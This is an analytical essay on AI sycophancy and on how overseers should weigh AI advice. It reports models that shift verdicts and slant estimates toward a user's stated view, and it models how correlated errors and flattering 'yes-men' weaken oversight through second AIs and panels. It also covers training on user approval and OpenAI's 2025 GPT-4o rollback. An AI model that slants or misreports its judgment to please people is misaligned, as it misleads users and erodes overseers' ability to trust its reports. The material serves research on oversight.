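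Current AI systems only partly fit this picture. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, 21 times per story, to see how settled each model's answer was. They then had a user state the opposite opinion fairly confidently. Across ten models, the user's opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own answers were divided than when all 21 had matched. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for opposing advice. The rate at which models changed their minds dropped steeply once their initial confidence passed a certain level.

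But Huang and Zhang found that some models yielded to the user even on questions they had seemed certain about. The user's opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of switching by 92 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided, and by 17.5 points on those where its answers had all matched. The opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5 for either kind of story. If the AI in the software example yielded at Sonnet 5's rates, its warning would lower the overseer's confidence to about 6%. A warning from an AI that never yields when confident would lower it further, while the simple formula lowers it only to 21%.

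### When the advice is an estimate

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no, and an AI can then shade its answer toward the user without abandoning its own judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, offer a model of this, which they use to explain an experiment in which sycophantic advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The AI in the model pays a penalty equal to the square of the distance between its message and its own estimate, and earns a reward for each unit by which the message moves in the user's direction. It adds slant until a further unit would cost more than it earns, so that:

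message = truth + noise + slant

The noise is the error in the AI's own estimate. The slant is positive for a user who leans toward a high number and negative for one who leans toward a low number. A user who knows the average slant should subtract it from the message, then move their own estimate part of the way toward the result. The share of the distance they should move is:

weight = U ÷ (U + N + S)

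U is the variance of the user's own uncertainty, N is the variance of the AI's noise, and S is the variance of the slant around its average. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical size of an error.)

Suppose the overseer expects a software change to cut server costs by 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and leans toward expecting a large saving. The AI's own estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points, but the AI slants its answer toward a larger saving by an average of 3 points. It answers "16%". If the overseer takes this at face value, they give it a weight of 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8, and raise their estimate to 14.8%. If they know the slant is exactly 3 points, they should treat the answer as 13% and raise their estimate to 12.4%. If the slant varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the weight falls to two thirds and they should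 raise their estimate only to 12%.

An overseer who knows the AI's slant exactly can subtract it and recover the AI's own estimate. If the AI always reports a figure halfway between its own estimate and the overseer's, an overseer who knows this can recover the AI's estimate by doubling the gap between their own estimate and the reported figure. Yes-or-no answers can't be corrected this way, because even an overseer who knows that c is exactly 0.5 can't tell which agreements were sincere.

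Estimates also differ in that agreement can be a reason to lower one's confidence. If the AI in the example answers "10%", the same as the overseer's own figure, subtracting the slant leaves 7%, and the overseer should lower their estimate to 8%. An AI that usually slants its estimates toward the overseer's hopes but this time only matches their figure has probably found discouraging evidence.

When an adviser's slant is hard to predict, its variance adds noise to the advice. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) similarly finds that biased political pundits are less informative to a suspicious voter when their preferences are unknown.

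Suppose the model includes a second overseer who leans the other way, toward a low figure, and expects a saving of 4%, so the two start 6 points apart. If both correct for the average slant, the advice brings them to within 2 points of each other on average, however large that average slant is. If the AI is more slanted than they expect, each mistakes the excess for evidence, and every extra point of slant leaves them 1.3 points further apart. Overseers who expected no slant would end up 6 points apart on average, as far apart as they started.

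Richard Suen's *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025) shows that Bayesian reasoners who see the same public information can remain divided when they are uncertain, and disagree, about how biased it is.

### Overseers who are too suspicious

An overseer who overestimates the conformity rate discards useful evidence. If the AI in Case 2 is honest but the overseer believes its conformity rate is 0.8, hearing "safe" leaves them 74% sure when they should be 95% sure. They then hold back every change and lose the 0.51 that the advice was worth. The opposite mistake, trusting an AI whose rate is 0.8, loses 0.30. Needless suspicion therefore loses more at these stakes, though a higher penalty for unsafe releases would reverse the order.

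The suspicious overseer merely learns too little from yes-or-no answers, but asking for estimates can leave them further from the truth than not asking. If the AI adds no slant but the overseer subtracts 3 points from every answer, their final estimates will be 2.4 points too low on average, even though their starting estimates were unbiased.

Overseers do not always need a precise figure for c. In Case 2, they should act on the AI's agreement whenever they expect c to be below about one half. An overseer who guesses 0.4 when c is actually 0 therefore still releases the right changes and gains the full 0.51. The error matters more if the overseer must report their confidence to someone else, because they would report 83% instead of 95%.

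## Agreement among advisers who share evidence or errors

An AI with a conformity rate of zero always reports its own judgment, but the overseer may still need to discount its agreement. If the AI read the same test report as the overseer, its answer partly repeats what the overseer already knows. The AI may also be prone to the same mistakes as the overseer, or as the other AI systems the overseer consults. Correcting only for sycophancy does not account for this shared evidence or these shared errors.

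### Averaging or multiplying

Suppose the overseer thinks the change is 70% likely to be safe and an honest AI says 90%. Averaging the two gives 80%. Multiplying the odds, 7 to 3 by 9 to 1, gives 21 to 1, or about 95%. The rules also differ when the overseer and the AI give the same figure. If both say 70%, averaging leaves the overseer at 70%, as though the second opinion added nothing, while multiplying gives 84%.

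Multiplying two people's odds is right when they have separate evidence and both started from even odds. In 2016 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and three co-authors defended this as a simple rule for learning from other people's confidence. Its main feature, which they called "synergy", is that two moderately confident people can end up more confident than either was alone.

If the two started from something other than even odds, each figure already includes that starting point, and multiplying counts it twice. Dividing by it once corrects this:

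combined odds = overseer's odds × AI's odds ÷ odds they both started from

Suppose both knew that 80% of the team's changes are safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds are then 21 ÷ 4, or 5.25 to 1, and the probability is 84%. Two parties can agree that a change is probably safe even when their evidence conflicts. Here, the overseer's own evidence must have counted against safety, since it lowered the overseer's estimate from 80% to 70%.

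The same division keeps shared evidence from being counted twice. If both advisers started from even odds and read the same test report, which supports 60% by itself (3 to 2), and the rest of their evidence is separate, the combined odds are 21 ÷ 1.5, or 14 to 1 (about 93%).

Averaging is right when both have exactly the same evidence, one of them has misread it, and the overseer has no idea which. The correct figure is then equally likely to be 70% or 90%, so the overseer should be 80% sure. Multiplying suits cases where the two have different information.

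In papers published in 1974 and 1977, the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed a more general approach that treats an expert's opinion as data with its own likelihood ratio. For example, an overseer may know that an AI is nine times as likely to answer "safe" about a safe change as about an unsafe one. When the AI answers "safe", the overseer can multiply their odds that the change is safe by 9 without knowing the AI's prior, provided its errors are independent of their own.

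### How overlap shrinks advice

Amin and colleagues work out how overlap affects numerical estimates. In their model, there are many cues about an unknown quantity, each equal to the true value plus an independent error. The human and the AI each average the cues they have. The precision of an average, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, grows in proportion to the number of cues.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. If τ_H is the precision of the human's average and τ_A is the precision of the AI's, the AI's advice adds:

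new precision = (1 − λ)² ÷ (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

With no overlap, the new precision equals τ_A, so the advice counts in full. Suppose the overseer and the AI are each estimating how much a change will cut server costs. Each has a typical error of half a percentage point, so the variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. If the overseer already has three quarters of the AI's cues, the new precision is 0.0625 ÷ (0.25 − 0.1406), or about 0.57. An overseer who overlooked the overlap would count the advice at a precision of 4, about seven times the correct figure.

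These figures would fit an overseer and an AI with four cues each, three of them shared, where every cue has a precision of 1. The AI's one new cue would add 1 to the overseer's precision if the overseer could see it separately. It adds only 0.57 because the overseer has only two averages and can't separate the new cue from the shared ones. If the AI listed its cues one by one, the overseer could set aside the three shared cues and gain the full 1 from the fourth.

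Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field and much less on how capable the AI is. If a better AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the proportion of redundant ones stays the same. Overlap changes when the AI gains access to a different kind of data, or when people change what they look at. Developers could also reduce it by training AI systems to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

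### When an informative AI makes estimates worse

Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest on shared evidence. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people do this, and a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances. They split the benefit of advice into its marginal value and a penalty for misuse, so an informative AI can do harm if the penalty is larger than the value.

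The table continues the server example with an overlap of three quarters and an overseer whose estimate had a precision of 1 before they saw any evidence. It shows the expected squared error of the final estimate, so lower is better.

| Precision of the AI's estimate | Overseer alone | Overseer who allows for overlap | Overseer who neglects overlap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.204 | 0.333 |
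| 4 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 0.167 |

When the AI's precision is 4, the marginal value of its advice is 0.021. An overseer who neglects the overlap loses 0.006 of that but still benefits from the advice. However, they will be overconfident, believing their typical error is 0.33 points when it is 0.43.

When the AI's precision is 2, the marginal value is only 0.007 and the penalty is 0.011, so the overseer would do better without the advice. The weaker AI adds little new information, but the overseer still counts the shared cues twice. In this model, neglecting overlap can make advice harmful only if more than half of the AI's cues are shared. When three quarters are shared, the advice helps only if the AI's precision exceeds 2.5.

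When the AI's precision is 5, an overseer who neglects overlap does worse than the AI alone and should adopt its estimate. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI systems keep improving and people never learn to allow for overlap. An overseer who allows for it always improves on the AI's estimate if they have some evidence the AI lacks.

In practice nobody can count cues. Guo and colleagues instead use records of past decisions to measure what an AI adds. An analyst fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from people's judgments and another that also uses the AI's output. The analyst then compares the payoffs of the best decisions each model supports. A small difference means that the AI's output is irrelevant to the decision or that people's judgments already reflect it.

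### Where overlap comes from

An overseer and an AI often share evidence because the overseer chose what the AI would read. If the overseer pastes in only the test report that convinced them, the AI's advice can't reflect what the error logs contain.

People and AI systems have also learned from many of the same texts. If a popular programming guide wrongly describes a function as safe, the overseer and the AI may both believe it without consulting each other. They may also share habits of reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports similar inconsistencies in how people and language models answer everyday reasoning problems. For most of the tested combinations of problem type and wording, one model's answers matched individual participants' answers as closely as the participants' answers matched one another's.

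The overseer's opinion may also have come from an AI. They may have asked a different assistant the day before, or read a colleague's summary without knowing that an AI wrote it. When an AI reasonably takes the overseer's stated opinion into account, its answer already includes that opinion.

Despite these links, people and AI systems make fairly different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at detecting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. The models tended to judge the same images correctly, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but the correlations between people and a model were 0.26 to 0.34. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 human judgments on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI. The errors of human groups and a model had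 a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. A person's own view, formed without AI, may therefore be a better check on an AI than a second AI.

AI assistance seems to erode this advantage. In the same study, groups of three people without assistance correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw Sonnet's suggestions correctly answered 20.6% of them, although they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. If every question had only two possible answers, these results would mean that a group's agreement with Sonnet multiplied the odds that Sonnet was right by 1.2 without assistance and by about 1.05 with it. With more possible answers, both ratios would be higher, since two wrong answers could then differ. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design these comparisons to isolate the effect of assistance.

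### When two AI systems make the same mistake

Overseers often ask a second AI to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two advisers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

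If the advisers were independent, the formula would reduce to p₁p₂. The rest of it comes from their tendency to err on the same claims. The table applies the formula to two honest AIs that are each 90% accurate and both answer "safe". It assumes that their errors are equally correlated on safe and unsafe changes, and that the overseer's own 70% is independent of both.

| Correlation of errors | Chance that both approve an unsafe change | Likelihood ratio of two "safe" answers | Share due to the second AI | Confidence, starting from 70% |
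|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81 | × 9 | 99.5% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 25 | × 2.8 | 98.3% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 20 | × 2.2 | 97.9% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 13.5 | × 1.5 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 9 | × 1 | 95% |

A second AI's agreement loses most of its value as evidence when its errors are even moderately correlated with the first AI's. If their errors were independent, its agreement would multiply the odds that the answer is right by a further 9, but at a correlation of 0.36 it multiplies them by only 2.2.

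A common remedy is to choose the second AI from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 openly available models. They used simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity which claims it treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

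The formula shows why the benefit is small. In the software example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared false approvals from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one of the AIs with one that is 95% accurate reduces them to 2.9%. An overseer choosing a second adviser should therefore care about its accuracy at least as much as about who made it.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

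Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models after subtracting the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, but the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

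An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error, so a model that never contradicts itself can pass however often it is wrong.

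### Panels and repeated questions

Adding more AIs helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If n advisers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

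The average correlation was 0.39, so Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. In 1985, the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived the same kind of limit for numerical estimates from human experts. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. Unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time, or odds of about 10,000 to 1.

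Some of these apparent errors may arise because models and people follow different conventions. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so models that all interpret "contradiction" more broadly than people do would appear to share a mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge, but could not determine how much of the correlation came from shared training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

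Advisers can also err together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two AIs are each 99% accurate on the easy half of all changes and 81% accurate on the hard half, and their errors are independent within each half. If both call a change "safe", the likelihood ratio is about 45, instead of the 81 it would be if each were 90% accurate on every change. An overseer who could tell which changes were hard would do better, because the ratio is about 18 for a hard change and 9,801 for an easy one.

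Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation difficulty explains. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model tried to interpret a teammate's behaviour in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to interpret than others, and this difference alone predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, but measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed. The questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for AI systems. If so, an overseer's sense that a question is easy would be a poor guide to whether the AIs can be trusted on it.

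Correlations between pairs of advisers are not enough to predict how often every member of a large panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs. That was only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key or the automatic grading would also make every model look wrong. But if 5.2% of unsafe changes fooled every available AI, the likelihood ratio of unanimous approval could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.052, or about 19, so the overseer who starts at 70% could not get past 98%, however many AIs they asked.

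Asking one AI the same question many times gives even weaker confirmation, since every answer comes from the same training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of a set of graduate-level science questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Consistency was some evidence of correctness for every model tested, but that evidence was weakest for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model.

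Panels can be useful if their members fail on different questions. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the most common answer among separately trained models to check solutions, and identifies low correlation between their errors as the condition for this to work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose such models in advance. They estimated how much structure two models' answers shared by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress them together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Models whose answers shared less structure had fewer wrong answers in common on unrelated tests, but differences in meaning did not predict shared errors. Panels of five models chosen for structural diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally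 capable panels.

### When unanimity weakens the evidence

In all these cases, another "safe" adds little but does no harm. It can reduce the overseer's confidence if there is a chance that a single hidden cause controls all the answers. Suppose the overseer consults several AIs that are each 90% accurate, and thinks it equally likely that all of them are honest and independent or that all of them agree with whatever the overseer believes. If n advisers all answer "safe", the likelihood ratio is:

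(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Advisers who all answer "safe" | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the change is safe | Probability that they are all yes-men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.79 | 81% | 64% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 79% | 71% |
| 10 | 1.35 | 76% | 80% |

Ten honest advisers would all approve a safe change only 35% of the time, because at least one would usually make a mistake, whereas ten yes-men would always approve it. The more advisers agree, the more likely the overseer is dealing with yes-men, so confidence that the change is safe falls back toward 70%, but never below it.

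A single dissent reverses the conclusion, because it shows that the advisers aren't yes-men. If nine answer "safe" and one answers "unsafe", the likelihood ratio is 9 to the power of 8, or about 43 million. That figure is correct only if honest advisers are fully independent, which the measurements above contradict, but nine approvals out of ten can still be much better evidence than ten out of ten.

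*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. When 1% of line-ups are biased and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

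Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that freed a defendant in a capital case if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict. Their line-up model gives the rule some support, since the probability of guilt would be barely above 50% if 23 witnesses were unanimous. A court would acquit because it needs a much higher probability to convict, even though unanimity in the model is not evidence of innocence.

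A hidden flaw in shared evidence can make AI advisers agree even when none of them is sycophantic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test report comes from the wrong version of the software and would lead any AI that read it to answer "safe", but the AIs are otherwise honest and independent. The likelihood ratio of unanimous approval is then about 8 for one adviser and 67 for three, but it falls to 36 for ten. After the third approval, the overseer would learn more by checking where the report came from than by asking another AI to read it.

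The more accurate advisers are, the more of them can agree before their unanimity becomes suspicious. Ten honest advisers who are each independently right 99% of the time would all approve a safe change about 90% of the time. If there were an even chance that all ten were yes-men, their unanimous approval would still be 1.90 times as likely for a safe change as for an unsafe one, only slightly below the 1.97 for a single approval.

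## Why an adviser may conform or exaggerate

An overseer who knew why an adviser conforms could better predict when an AI's agreement is automatic, but the conformity rate doesn't reveal the reason. Economists have studied this problem in human advisers for decades by working out which answer earns the greatest reward, given what the adviser knows and how the adviser is rewarded. Some reward schemes favour agreement, and others favour exaggerated disagreement.

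### Rewarding an adviser for matching the boss

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), workers conform because the firm has no objective measure of their performance and relies on a supervisor's judgment. The essay *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best setting for a machine. The boss has a rough estimate, and a worker can get a more accurate one by working hard. If nobody will learn the true number, the boss can reward the worker only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

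This reward works well while the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks. The worker's best guess at the boss's estimate is then their own best estimate of the true number, so they do best by reporting it honestly. They also have a reason to put in effort, because a more accurate worker will on average come closer to the boss's estimate.

A hint about the boss's view changes this. Suppose the number is the percentage by which a software change will cut server costs. The worker's estimate has an error variance of 4, and the boss's has an error variance of 16. The worker also hears a rumour that reports the boss's estimate with an error variance of 5. If all these errors are independent and the worker has no other information, the best estimate of the true saving puts 84% of the weight on the worker's own figure and 16% on the rumour. The best guess at the boss's estimate puts 20% on the worker's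 figure and 80% on the rumour. A worker whose own figure is 6%, and who hears that the boss expects 16%, should believe 7.6% but report 14%.

Stronger rewards make the worker work harder, but they also make it more profitable to find out what the boss thinks. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully.

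A boss in this model should hide their own estimate until the worker has reported. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain, and suggests this is because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Many AI users also state their opinion before asking for advice, which tells the adviser far more about what they think than a rumour would.

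Bosses may reward agreement even when they can measure performance. *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports an experiment in which three workers performed a task, and a manager who could see their results decided which of them got the higher payment. The manager could also see their opinions on artistic taste and public policy, which had nothing to do with the task. When workers could revise their opinions after learning the manager's, most did, and those who had performed worse conformed more. Many managers rewarded performance, but a significant proportion also rewarded agreement. Tying the managers' own pay to the workers' output made them favour performance more, but did not stop them from rewarding agreement. Some workers conformed even when a random draw set the payments, so the prospect of a reward explains most but not all of the conformity.

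### Looking accurate on a yes-or-no question

An adviser may also conform to seem competent. Cheng and Reshidi discuss a 2006 model by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which a source reports which of two answers is true and wants its audience to think it is well informed. Better sources agree with the audience's prior belief more often, so the audience takes agreement as a sign of quality.

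Suppose the overseer is 70% sure that a software change is safe, and thinks the adviser is equally likely to be perfect or only 60% accurate. A perfect adviser answers "safe" 70% of the time, and an honest weak one 54% of the time. A "safe" answer raises the overseer's estimate that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 56%, and an "unsafe" answer lowers it to 39%. A weak adviser can match the perfect adviser's rate by also answering "safe" in about 35% of the cases it judges unsafe. Its "safe" answers are then only 1.2 times as likely when the change is safe as when it is unsafe, down from 1.5 times.

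The overseer here never finds out whether the answer was right, whereas the evaluator in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) always does. The evaluator judges the adviser's ability by comparing the answer with the truth. (Economists call statements "cheap talk" if they take no money or effort to make.) The adviser doesn't know their own ability and wants to seem as able as possible. In the yes-or-no version, the adviser can report honestly only if their average accuracy is at least as high as the evaluator's confidence in the more likely answer.

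Suppose an overseer is 70% sure a change is safe, and an adviser with 90% accuracy judges it unsafe. The adviser should then think the change only 21% likely to be safe, so "unsafe" is the answer more likely to be right. If the overseer is 95% sure, the same judgment still leaves the change 68% likely to be safe, so the adviser is more likely to be right by answering "safe", whatever their own judgment. This makes no difference if the overseer would have released the change anyway. But if release requires 99% confidence, an honest "safe" would have raised the overseer from 95% to 99.4%, enough to release the change. This adviser's "safe" leaves the overseer at 95%, because the adviser would have said it either way.

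Honesty isn't guaranteed even at 70%, because the reputation an answer earns depends on how the overseer interprets it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find three equilibria, meaning patterns in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour given what the other expects:

| What the adviser does | Overseer's confidence after "safe" |
|---|---|
| Always reports their own judgment | 95% |
| Reports a judgment of "unsafe" two thirds of the time, and otherwise answers "safe" | 84% |
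| Gives answers unrelated to their judgment, which the overseer ignores | 70% |

Advice from the same adviser, with the same accuracy and the same reward, can therefore deserve very different discounts. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani), a laboratory experiment, partly supports the theory. Participants reported more truthfully when the answer was more uncertain beforehand, and when the people judging them assumed they were truthful. But the experiment produced some behaviour the standard theory does not predict.

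### Looking accurate with an estimate

An adviser who gives an estimate can shade it slightly, and one who cares about reputation nearly always has a reason to. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when the adviser's evidence can vary continuously, fully truthful reporting is possible only in special cases, such as when the evidence is either perfect or pure noise, or when nobody has any prior opinion about the answer.

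Advisers who don't know their own ability tend to shift their reports toward what the overseer expects, because an extreme report is likely to look poorly informed. Suppose the overseer expects a saving of 10%, with a variance of 16, and asks the adviser what the new evidence alone indicates. The evidence indicates 18%, with an error variance of 4, and combining it with the prior gives a best estimate of 16.4%. In a model of this kind, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that the adviser does best to claim that the evidence alone indicated 16.4%. An overseer who takes that claim literally will combine it with the prior again and arrive at 15.1%.

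Advisers who know their own ability may instead have an incentive to exaggerate. An adviser with good evidence relies more on it and less on the shared prior, so the best advisers' estimates tend to be furthest from that prior. If the overseer asks for a best estimate, an adviser can therefore look more able by overstating how far its estimate is from the overseer's figure.

Overseers who understand these incentives can correct for them, so advisers can't systematically fool them, but the advice becomes vaguer. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), the adviser can credibly convey the direction of their information but not its strength, so the adviser has at most two credible messages. In the server example, these might be "more than 10%" and "less than 10%". An overseer who hears "more than 10%" should raise their estimate to about 12.9%, whether the adviser privately thinks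 11% or 18%.

Hiring rival advisers does not remove the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, under standard assumptions about the advisers' preferences and as long as their evidence is independent given the truth, each reports just as they would alone, even if the rewards depend on seeming better than the others. A direct payment for accurate reports could restore honesty, if the overseer can design one.

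How much prior knowledge makes advice useless depends on the model. In *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information* (Vong, 2025), a decision-maker should ignore an adviser who cares about reputation, however well informed that adviser is, exactly when the prior information is of moderate quality. In the yes-or-no model above, advice becomes useless when the prior is strong.

### Looking unbiased

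An honest adviser may also distort their advice to avoid seeming biased. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker suspects they always favour one option. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she recommends against it, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice on other matters. If she cares enough about having that later advice followed, she will recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

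An honest adviser who is suspected of flattery and wants influence over later decisions has a reason to object to a change they believe is safe. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is honest and 90% accurate, and a 20% chance that they are a yes-man who approves every change. If the adviser correctly answers "safe", the chance that they are honest falls to 78%, because an honest adviser approves only 90% of safe changes and a yes-man approves all of them. If the adviser answers "unsafe", the chance rises to 100%, even if the change turns out to be safe, because a yes-man would have approved it.

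Trying to look independent can be self-defeating. The more often honest advisers object, the more approval damages an adviser's reputation, so a biased adviser gains less by approving. Morris proves that if the honest adviser cares enough about reputation, the answers convey no information.

Reputation can also improve advice. A biased adviser may give less slanted advice to preserve their influence, and the decision-maker may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

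### Training on human approval

Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' answers. In one common method, raters choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the AI to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Like Prendergast's boss, raters who can't tell which answer is true have only their own opinion to judge the answers by.

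Suppose a rater is 70% sure that a change is safe, but an AI with 90% accuracy judges it unsafe. Taking both into account, the chance that the change is safe is 21%. The rater approves checked answers only if they are correct, and unchecked answers only if they match the rater's own view. "Unsafe" is then approved only when the rater checks it and finds it correct. "Safe" is approved every time the rater doesn't check, and 21% of the time when they do. The honest answer, "unsafe", is therefore approved more often than "safe" only if raters check more than 63% of answers.

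Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported early evidence of this pressure in work first released in 2023. According to Cheng and Reshidi, the team found that five AI assistants moved their answers toward the view a user expressed, and attributed this partly to raters who preferred agreeable answers. Other work from 2023 found that sycophancy increased as models became larger and as developers trained them to follow instructions.

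On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company explained that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

User approval influenced both how OpenAI trained its sycophantic model and its decision to release it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Users in comparison tests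 liked the new version, which persuaded the company to launch it.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the standing instructions it gives the model. But a developer that stops rewarding agreement in training may lose users to more agreeable competitors. A 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited by Cheng and Reshidi, found that sycophancy was widespread in current models and harmed users' judgment, yet people trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

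### Looking as reliable as advertised

Cheng and Reshidi's December 2026 paper shows how sycophancy could arise even if nobody rewarded agreement. In their model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, for example by publishing its score on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the AI is as reliable on tax. Through training, the company sets in advance how the AI turns its assessment into an answer. The company wants the user to be as confident as possible that the AI is as reliable on tax as advertised. The user knows how the company would train a less reliable AI to answer, but not whether this AI is less reliable than advertised.

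When the answer is an estimate, one close to what the overseer already expects suggests a weak AI. Suppose the overseer expects a software change to save 10% of server costs, with a variance of 16. An AI as reliable as advertised has evidence with an error variance of 4, so its best estimate lies 80% of the way from 10% to the figure the evidence indicates. The actual AI's evidence has an error variance of 16, so its best estimate lies only halfway. Honest estimates from the advertised AI would typically differ from the overseer's by 3.6 percentage points, and those from the actual AI by 2.8.

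The company's loss of reputation has three parts:

- The AI's answers may follow a different pattern from those the advertised AI would give. This counts against the AI even if the user never checks an answer.
- A check tends to expose the AI's lower accuracy, since even its honest answers land further from the truth than the advertised AI's would. Training can reduce this loss only by steering the AI toward answers that users check less.
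- If the AI reports something other than its own assessment, a check tends to find the answer still further from the truth. This loss grows with the square of the distortion.

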